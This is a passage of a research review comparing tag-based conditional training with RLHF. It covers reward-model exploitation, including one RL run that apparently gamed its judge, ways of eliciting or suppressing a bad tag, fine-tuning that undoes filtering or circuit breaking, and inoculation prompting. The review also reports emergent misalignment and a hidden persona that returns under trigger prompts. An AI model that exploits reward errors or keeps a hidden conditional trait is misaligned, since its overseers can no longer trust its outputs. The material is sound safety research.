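| Springer and colleagues | SFT with annotations | Variety lost without annotations | Answers still depended on annotations | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | SFT with labels | Not tested separately | Model still labelled its answers | Not tested |
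| Castillo and colleagues | SFT with steered conversations | Not tested separately | Worked for one concept at a time | Not tested |

The empty last column matters most for conditioning on several rewards. The annotated models would allow a simple test because their annotations have separate fields for topic, style and sentiment. Researchers could change the style field while keeping the topic field fixed, before and after fine-tuning, and measure what else changes in the output.

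### What reinforcement learning could do to a tag

Reinforcement learning could weaken a tag's effect even if the model forgot nothing. In the earlier example of neutral, kind and insulting text, the model produced an insult 1.1% of the time after the good tag and 90% after the bad one. Suppose a developer rewards every answer without an insult with 1 and every insult with 0, whatever the tag, with β = 0.25. The ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds against an insult by exp(1/0.25), or about 55. The insult rate then falls to 14% after the bad tag and 0.02% after the good one.

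The tag still works, but its range has shrunk from 89 percentage points to 14. The developer may want that for insults. But a reward that always favours long answers would also shrink the range of a brevity tag, and the user would lose a useful choice.

The KL penalty offers only limited protection because it is computed only on the prompts used in training. If none of those prompts carry a tag, the penalty doesn't directly measure how the model's response to tags has changed.

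The closest experiment uses personas written in the prompt, such as a carpenter or a young child, instead of pretrained tags. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school mathematics in several ways, then tested how consistently it played an assigned persona. In the reinforcement learning runs, a program rewarded the model only when its final answer was correct.

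| Mathematics training | Persona consistency |
|---|---|
| None | 3.19 |
| SFT | 2.53 |
| SFT with personas in prompts, ordinary answers | 2.88 |
| SFT with personas in prompts, answers in character | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with personas in prompts | 3.41 |

Supervised fine-tuning weakened the control learned in pretraining more than reinforcement learning did. Putting personas in the prompts helped preserve it in both cases, even though the reinforcement learning reward did not depend on whether the model stayed in character.

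Oh and colleagues explain how rewarding correct answers can still change style. If the model solves a problem with probability μ when it writes in a given style, the ideal update multiplies the probability of that style by a number proportional to

1 − μ + μ · exp(1/β)

Suppose a model uses a childlike style and a textbook style equally often, and solves 40% of problems in the first and 80% in the second. At β = 0.5, the childlike style falls from 50% to 37% of answers, although the reward doesn't penalise the style itself. A tag for simple language could become less effective in the same way if simpler explanations led to more mistakes.

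*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also provides a small piece of evidence about capability. A model with extra training before its fine-tuning solved 63.2% of a set of software problems, against 61.2% for a model without it. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. The advantage survived, but 20 steps is a very short run, and the experiment used only one random seed.

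### The missing experiment

The main studies of pretrained labels stop before this stage. Gao and colleagues did not study how their web-address labels interact with post-training, and Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Minder and colleagues say it is an open problem whether control survives reinforcement learning.

A direct test would pretrain one model with tags for politeness and length, and another on the same text without tags. Both would then go through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with tags in different stages:

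| Run | Pretraining | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tags | No tags | No tags |
| 2 | Tags | Tags in 10% of examples | No tags |
| 3 | Tags | Tags in 10% of examples | Tags in 10% of prompts |
| 4 | No tags | Tags in 10% of examples | Tags in 10% of prompts |

Run 1 is ordinary post-training. Runs 2 and 3 show how much exposure to the tags the model needs during post-training to keep following them. Comparing runs 3 and 4 shows whether pretraining with tags still helps once post-training includes them. Researchers would do the full set of runs twice, once with a reward model and once with tasks that a program can check, to cover both common forms of reinforcement learning.

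After each stage, they would sample answers with no tags and with all four combinations of polite or blunt and short or long. Averages over the combinations would not be enough. Suppose the politeness scores after reinforcement learning were:

| | Short tag | Long tag |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tag | 90 | 85 |
| Blunt tag | 30 | 75 |

After post-training, the politeness tag moves the score by 60 points in short answers but only 10 in long ones, so a user who wants a long, blunt answer can no longer get one. Control seems to have survived if we look only at the average effect, which is 35 points.

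## What is gained and lost compared with reinforcement learning from feedback?

Conditioning gives users more control after training, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward more efficiently. In two direct comparisons, one on toxicity and one mainly on mathematics, conditioning matched or slightly beat reinforcement learning once the model also trained on its own newly generated answers. Both comparisons were limited to fine-tuning, and neither involved an attacker. No published study seems to have compared conditioning from the start of pretraining with a working RLHF model.

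### How each method reweights the same answers

Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Conditioning on a score of at least t gives

p(answer | prompt, score ≥ t) = p(answer | prompt) / p(score ≥ t | prompt)

for every answer that reaches t, and zero for the others. With t = 1, the first answer disappears, and dividing the other two probabilities by 0.30 gives 0.83 and 0.17.

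Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β). At β = 1 the products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing them by their sum, 1.75, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

| | Start | Conditioned on at least 1 | RL, β = 1 | RL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with reward 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Answer with reward 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
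| Answer with reward 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mean reward | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

At β = 0.5, reinforcement learning gets a higher mean reward than conditioning while moving less far from the starting model. This follows from its objective, J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀), which looks for the highest reward at a given distance. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that multiplying by exp(r/β) is optimal. Taking the logarithm of q(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z gives r(x) = β · log(q(x)/π₀(x)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

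J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, q)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals q.

At β = 0.625, reinforcement learning reaches the same mean reward as conditioning, 1.17, with a lower divergence of 0.71. It produces more of the best answers, but 22% of its answers still have a reward of 0. Conditioning removes every answer below the threshold, but the answer with reward 1 is still five times as likely as the answer with reward 2. Conditioning may therefore better suit a safety requirement, where the aim is to avoid failures rather than maximise an average.

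The two methods are nevertheless closely related. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that conditioning on good feedback gives the optimal policy for KL-penalised reinforcement learning when the penalty weight β is 1 and the reward is log p(good feedback | answer). If good feedback means passing a threshold, this reward is minus infinity for every answer that fails and 0 for every answer that passes, no matter how far it exceeds the threshold.

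A perfectly trained conditional model could also imitate the ideal result of RLHF at any β, chosen at run time. The method, which Sam Marks describes in the forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, is to draw a target score with probability proportional to p(score) · exp(score/β), then condition on that score. At β = 0.5, the program would draw target scores of 0, 1 and 2 in 13%, 35% and 52% of cases, which reproduces the last column of the table.

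Real models only approximate these ideals. Conditional training minimises KL(q, π), where q is the target distribution. This penalises a model for giving low probability to text that the target would often produce, so the model tends to keep the target's variety. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π, q), which penalises producing text that the target would rarely produce, so a model can do well while covering only part of the target. *RLHF bad, conditioning good*, another forum post, recommends conditioning when people want several different suggestions to choose from.

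### Conditioning needs good examples

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), the theory covers agents that learn from a fixed set of past episodes, as the Decision Transformer does. The result depends on three quantities. Let α be the share of episodes that reached the requested total reward, ε the chance that an action has something other than its usual outcome, and H the number of steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the average result falls short of the request by at most

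ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a target that falls by the amount of each reward the agent receives. If we treat a whole answer as one step, an ε of 1% and an α of 5% limit the shortfall to 0.22. With an α of 0.5%, the limit is 2.02, which is larger than the range of the reward, so the guarantee no longer constrains the shortfall.

When outcomes are certain, ε is zero and any positive α is enough in theory. With limited data, imperfect training adds a second error, and its bound also grows in proportion to 1/α. Using several rewards makes this much worse. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the conditioning formula for a list of rewards, where α is the share of examples that match the whole list. In the earlier example of five independent traits, that share was one in 100,000.

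When the requested score is higher than any in the data, α is zero, so the theory does not support the Decision Transformer practice of requesting unreachable returns.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that conditioning can't, in general, combine the good parts of different poor episodes into a better one. So the shortest paths that Chen and colleagues got from random walks were a favourable case. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine parts more reliably, and they need far fewer examples when success depends on many steps in a row. These advantages matter less for RLHF, where the reward model usually scores only the finished answer.

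Reinforcement learning also requires a model that already gives some good answers, because it can only reward what the model produces. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. It was less effective on competition problems, and the models that did best after it were generally those that had already solved more problems when given several attempts. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain much more than making the model four times as large.

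In practice, reinforcement learning differs by drawing new answers as the model improves, although conditioning can do this too. In the example of three answers, 1,000 samples from the starting model contain about 50 with a reward of 2. After conditioning on a reward of at least 1, the next 1,000 contain about 167. Training on these new samples, labelled with their true rewards, makes it easier for the model to learn to respond to a request for a reward of 2.

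### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing. The training data contain 1,000 examples of each choice. About 100 of the gambles paid 2, and these are the only examples with that reward, so a model conditioned on a reward of 2 will always gamble. It will earn 0.2 on average instead of the sure reward of 1. Reinforcement learning compares the average rewards of the two choices, so it learns to take the sure one.

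More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned to predict what an agent that received a reward of 2 probably did, rather than what an agent should do to get a high reward.

Here the user could fix the problem by requesting 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case that no request can fix. One action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while another succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half of all successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, compared with 90% for always picking the first action.

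Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem in games where chance matters, and proposed a remedy. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes by the agent's behaviour. It trains the groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help to predict what the environment will do by chance. Each episode then gets its group's average reward as its label, and the model learns to act on that label. These are the best average results for each method, where 1.0 is the maximum:

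| Task | Conditioned on actual reward | Conditioned on average reward (ESPER) | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The remedy still uses conditioning, so the choice of label causes the problem. Most standard tests of these methods involve little randomness, which helps explain why the problem was easy to miss.

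Luck plays no part if a language model's answer always gets the same score, as it does from a fixed classifier, but it matters again when graders are noisy. Suppose every rater gives a plain answer 4 out of 5, while 10% of raters give a provocative answer 5 and the rest give it 1. If each training answer carries one person's rating, asking the model for a 5 produces the provocative answer, even though its average rating is only 1.4. Such disagreement is common. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time.

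A language model judge that samples its verdicts, or a score that depends on how a user or website happened to respond, can cause the same problem. Developers can reduce it by averaging several ratings of each answer. They can also train a reward model on the ratings and use its scores as labels, as in SteerLM. The reward model gives each answer one fixed score that tends towards the average opinion.

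### Does conditioning exploit reward errors less?

Even a reward model that scores consistently can be wrong, and training can exploit its errors. The safety argument for conditioning is that a user can request a score that is good but not extreme. *RLHF bad, conditioning good* suggests choosing a score that people still regularly achieve. Answers with such a score should exploit the raters' biases less than the highest-scoring answers possible. Marks likewise favours requesting a percentile, such as the 95th, of the scores seen so far. He adds that human-written examples carry values that the score may omit. If the people in the data never break a vase to finish a task sooner, a model that imitates those people probably won't either, even if the reward ignores vases.

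A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 answers at their true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining answer has a true quality of 0 but scores 10 because it exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| Method | Share of exploits | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.1% | 0 |
| Conditioned on at least 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
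| Conditioned on at least 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| Conditioned on at least 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| Conditioned on at least 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| Ideal RL, β = 1.8 | 18% | 0.45 |
| Ideal RL, β = 1 | 93% | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 2, a score of 10 counts no more than a score of 2. In contrast, reinforcement learning at β = 1 multiplies the probability of the exploit, which scores 10, relative to that of an answer that scores 0 by about 22,000. No value of β brings the mean quality in this example above 0.46.

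But the protection comes from ignoring reward differences above a limit, which reinforcement learning can also do. If the developer caps the reward at 2 and makes β very small, the ideal result is the same as conditioning on a reward of at least 2. The table also shows the main objection to the safety argument, which is that honest answers become rarer as the requested score rises but the exploit does not, so an extreme request selects the exploit. *RLHF bad, conditioning good* accepts this and attributes the problem to the highest-scoring behaviour itself, whichever method finds it.

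Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens in general. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error, and assume that the two are independent. They then ask what happens to the average of V among answers with U ≥ t as t grows:

- If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not much rarer than large ones, and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of V falls back to its value without any selection.
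- If very large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, and true quality has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

Even in the second case, part of the requested score is error. If V and X are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, error makes up half of any requested score on average, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2.

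Kwa and colleagues found that the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting model and gaining nothing in true quality, though training won't necessarily find such a model. When the researchers used an open reward model to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed. However, they doubt that errors and quality are independent in practice. For example, when the harmlessness rewards favoured evasive answers, the error went together with unhelpfulness.

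Reinforcement learning's efficiency is less useful when the reward is flawed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites research finding that an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward at the same distance from the starting model, but not the true reward.

Fresh sampling also weakens the safety argument. Suppose a developer takes the answers that scored at least 2 in the example, trains a new model on them, and requests its top 5%. Exploits, which all score 10, made up 4% of those answers, so they make up 84% of the new selection. Marks anticipates this and suggests always keeping a fixed share, perhaps half, of the original human examples in the data. He also hopes unwanted strategies would spread slowly enough for people to notice them and give negative feedback.

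Marks presents these arguments as suggestive and in need of testing. One reader objected that a model trained only to imitate can behave erratically when it drifts into situations its training examples didn't cover. For example, a model that has never seen anyone near a vase hasn't learned how to move away from one.

### Quark against PPO

Because Korbak and colleagues left out their uncompetitive reinforcement learning runs, their pretraining paper contains no comparison with working RLHF. The first direct comparison came in 2022. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used GPT-2 large, a small model by current standards, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the original RLHF recipe. Quark repeats three steps:

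1. The model writes continuations with the tag for the best score in its prompt, and a reward function scores them.
2. The program adds them to a pool, sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own tag.
3. The model trains on all the groups with their tags, under a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

The reward for avoiding toxicity came from Perspective API. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the perplexity of the text under a larger model, where lower means more fluent. The story prompts come from a dataset that was not used in training.

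| Measure | Original model | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuation, usual prompts | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Toxic continuation, story prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, usual prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Perplexity, story prompts | 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Quark did slightly better on every measure, and also at making text more positive or more negative. But Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test for toxicity, so some of the improvement there could reflect its errors. When people compared the two methods' texts for the usual prompts, they judged each method's text less toxic in 12% of cases. Quark had a small lead on the story prompts, at 15% against 8%, and people more often found its text fluent.

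The method needed fresh samples generated with the best tag. The average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations was 0.19 with the full method, but 0.29 when the new text came from the original model and nearly the same when tags were chosen at random. Training only on the best fifth of the pool lowered toxicity to 0.12, but raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and nearly halved one measure of variety. Keeping the worse text in training, with its tags, seems to have prevented the model from overfitting to a small set of good examples.

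### Conditioning on written feedback

A newer comparison uses written comments instead of scores. Two different answers, one "redundant but correct" and the other "compact but full of typos", might both get a score of 0.8. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with comments from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in front of each prompt.

The first stage used a fixed set of answers, half of them correct. The second stage repeated three steps: the model wrote answers with a positive comment in its prompt, GPT-5-nano commented on those answers, and the model trained on them with the new comments. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO's scores came from the same GPT-5-nano prompt.

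| Training | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Imitating only correct answers | 30.4% |
| Conditioning, fixed answers | 28.8% |
| Conditioning, then fresh answers | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

Without fresh answers, conditioning did slightly worse than keeping only the correct ones, but with fresh answers it caught up with GRPO. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for the best reinforcement learning baseline. These results show that the two methods can perform about equally, but not that conditioning is better, because the 0.3-point lead is small and conditioning's score of 38.7% came with four updates per round of sampling. With one update per round, it scored 35.3%.

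Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores, although they were not correct more often. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that conditioning avoids exploiting the judge. The result fits the safety argument above, but the scores also covered qualities other than correctness, so some of GRPO's extra points may reflect real improvements in presentation.

Written feedback also has its own risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

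### Rewards inside pretraining

Reinforcement learning can also be used during pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Improving Pretraining, tested on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Given a passage from the pretraining corpus, the model writes several versions of the next 128 tokens. A stronger model judges these versions, sometimes alongside the original text or a safer rewrite. DPO on fresh samples then trains the first model to prefer the best version to the worst.

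Training an existing checkpoint with a reward for safety raised its average on a set of safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1, while standard training on the same text lowered it to 75.5. A run that rewarded factual accuracy raised the average on factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6. Improving one quality did not improve the other, so the developer has to include every wanted quality in the reward. The finished model has no input for changing the balance between them.

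The experiments from random weights used a simpler version in which the model imitates whichever text the judge prefers. The win rates compare each model's writing with that of the existing 1.4-billion-parameter checkpoint:

| Training from random weights | Safety | Win rate, ordinary openings | Win rate, unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Imitating safe rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
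| Judge picks original or rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3% | 25.8% |
| Judge picks model's own text or rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4% | 12.1% |

The rewrites alone produced nearly all the gain in safety, and the judge mainly improved the quality of the writing. Safety scores are hard to interpret for models that write this badly, because gibberish is rarely unsafe. In another run, Tan and colleagues trained the existing checkpoint on single samples of its own text with no judge, and its output collapsed into meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols.

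Their study therefore shows that feedback on a model's own text can help during pretraining. It didn't include a run with tags, so it doesn't show whether conditional training would have achieved the same with fewer resources.

### Compute, stability and control

Conditional training on existing text needs one score per segment, and developers can reuse the scores in later runs. Reinforcement learning needs new answers and new scores throughout training. In the quality experiment by Tan and colleagues, the judge compared all pairs among 16 continuations, or 120 pairs per passage. With 256 passages in each of 2,000 steps, it made about 61 million comparisons. Comparing each continuation with a single reference text took fewer comparisons but gave worse results.

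Conditioning reduces compute by less once it also uses samples generated during training. Quark still trained faster and had fewer parameters to train than PPO, which needs an additional model to predict rewards. Luo and colleagues' method generates and judges answers much as GRPO does. Yang and colleagues reported that Rewards-in-Context used much less compute than reinforcement learning, but Lee and colleagues did not find a large reduction in their comparison.

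Supervised training may damage a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics solutions lowered the average score on six unrelated tests by 4–8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. Their supervised runs used no tags and, as far as they describe, no KL penalty like Quark's, so conditional fine-tuning might do less damage. Reinforcement learning was less reliable at the earliest checkpoints, where some runs failed to improve.

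Control after training is the clearest advantage of conditioning over ordinary RLHF, although the hybrid methods that train on many preference weightings also offer some. Luo and colleagues tested their model on 500 competition problems with different comments in the prompt:

| Comment in the prompt | Correct answers | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
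| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Fully negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The same comments hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen's own assistant model. The conditioned model followed them, but with side effects. Asking for a verbose answer doubled the share of answers with code, and asking for code made answers less accurate even though the comment described them as correct. Luo and colleagues seem to have run this test before the stage with fresh answers, since 68.5% is close to the model's score on these problems before that stage (68.7%) and well below its score afterward (76.5%). It is therefore unclear how much control remained when the method matched GRPO.

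Fresh sampling can also change what a tag means. Each Quark tag marks a sample's rank in the pool, and the pool improves during training, so even text generated with the worst tag became steadily less toxic. The five tags stayed in the right order, but a given tag no longer stood for the same level of toxicity.

Some conditions can destabilise training. When Luo and colleagues included comments that praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and then trained on those answers. Average length kept falling and the loss became unstable. They stabilised training by removing comments about length from the requests used for sampling, but this left out a quality that many users would want to control.

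## Does conditioning leave unwanted behaviour within reach?

Yes, a model that has learned to predict bad text after a bad tag can still write such text, and some prompts elicit it without the tag. Hiding or suppressing the tag makes the text harder to elicit. Removing the text from the training data works better against specialised knowledge, but it has not worked reliably against tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Most of the evidence concerns one unwanted trait at a time, and none comes from models conditioned on several reward scores.

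### What the bad tag can bring out

In an online discussion of the 2023 pretraining paper, a reader asked about the bad tag. Korbak and colleagues replied that they had tried conditioning on it and that their models tended to produce toxic text. The text was not always toxic, because their threshold was so strict that most harmless sentences had also received the bad tag. They had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tags.

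An ordinary model can write the same insults, since it trains on the same corpus. The tag makes it possible to request them reliably. In the earlier example of 1,000 continuations, the tag raised the share of insults from 10% to 90%.

Context can have a similar effect when nobody sets a tag, because the model then infers from the context which tag applies. If an angry conversation raises the probability of the bad tag from the example's 10% to 90%, the overall insult rate rises to 81%, even if the insult rate after each tag stays the same. Ordinary models also match the tone of an angry conversation, so tagging doesn't create this problem. Setting the good tag should reduce it, but a strong enough context can outweigh the tag, as the list of email addresses apparently did.

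### Hiding or suppressing the tag

A developer who runs the model on its own servers can strip the bad tag from everything users send and always insert the good one. For models that others can download, one participant in the discussion suggested deleting the bad token and its embedding just before release. This would slow down anyone who wanted the bad mode, because they would have to rediscover the embedding, but the rest of the network would still contain what it had learned from the bad text. Deletion also works only for special tokens. SteerLM writes its ratings in ordinary words and digits, which a developer can't delete.

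Another suggestion was to block the direction inside the network that corresponds to the tag. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, and let u be a list of length one that points in the tag's direction. The program replaces h with

h − (h · u) u

which removes the part of h that lies along u. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Nobody in the discussion reported testing this on the tagged models. It may fail if later layers represent bad text in a different direction from the tag's embedding.

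The closest evidence comes from circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal states it used to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Under ordinary questioning, it worked about as well as removing the relevant text before training. But further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, so this kind of suppression can be fragile.

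### Does a model need bad examples to recognise harm?

Developers may also accept that the model knows how to write bad text, because this knowledge helps it recognise harm. Some results from earlier sections support this. Removing toxic documents without replacing them made NVIDIA's models worse at recognising offensive text, and training only on safe text raised the attack success rate in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

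O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the reply holds for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge. A model can pick up a propensity from many kinds of text, whereas detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents. In their tests, filtered models from the safety pretraining project did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their own filtered models did, but in those the filtering had removed specialised knowledge.

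### Removing the text instead

Methods for removing text differ in how much the model still gets to read:

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Everything, with tags | Everything, depending on the tag |
| Loss masking | Everything | Everything except the marked tokens |
| Token removal | Text with placeholders for the marked tokens | Everything except the marked tokens |
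| Document filtering | Only the documents that pass | Only what those documents teach |

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training documents for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Their stricter filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8% of the main corpus and 9% of a smaller collection used at the end of training. A looser filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the smaller collection and removed only 5% of it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

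The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated benchmarks. Training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. The models also held up well against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times what methods applied after pretraining could withstand. However, those tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

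Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage at once.

Filtering out whole documents also discards the harmless text around the unwanted part. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They marked the medical tokens with a small classifier, then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either masking the loss on those tokens or removing them.

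They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the compute the filtered model had used with token removal, and about one thirtieth with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

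The refusal results partly contradict the view that a model must know harmful material to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

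Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse one and discuss the other. A model trained on tagged text keeps the knowledge needed for such distinctions. In their tests, even a small increase in labelling errors also made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more useful text.

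### Asking for the bad trait during fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting is a form of conditioning for fine-tuning data that contain an unwanted trait. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction works like a bad tag written in plain language, but it requires only a description of the trait rather than the label for each piece of text that conditional training needs.

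Two groups developed the method independently and published it under the same name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts said that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model almost never used Spanish by default but still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model fine-tuned without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time, while the one trained with the instruction on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

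Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 95% with it. Learning to answer in Spanish could reduce the loss by 6.9 without the instruction but by only 0.05 with it.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. One general instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this misalignment for three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each. An instruction with similar wording that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

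In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on programming answers that all passed the visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems than before training, probably because it had learned to follow requests and write valid code. The researchers also reduced toxicity, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

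Instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before fine-tuning generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful traits often fail to produce them before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, replacing a single word made an instruction much less effective.

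### The trait can return

Inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 of about 3,100 examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, and all 90 used an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, four of ten models never made the claim, and three more made it at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the instruction used in training, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

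Prompts that resembled the instruction or meant the opposite could also bring the persona back. The effect varied greatly between training runs, and one such prompt had no effect on some models but brought the persona back 90% of the time in others. A different training instruction worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that instruction brought it back.

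*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller model fine-tuned on several kinds of bad advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Some of this increase may come from the model simply following the instruction, which asks for bad behaviour. The results with harmless prompts are more worrying, because a user could enter one by accident.

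Kwon and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would bring a trait back. They measured how similar prompts were in two ways, by the internal states they produced and by their wording and meaning, as judged by a separate language model. For misaligned answers in their 7-billion-parameter model, similarity in internal states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the effect, compared with 0.67 for wording and meaning. For writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer who tests only prompts that look like the training instruction could therefore miss others that bring the trait back.

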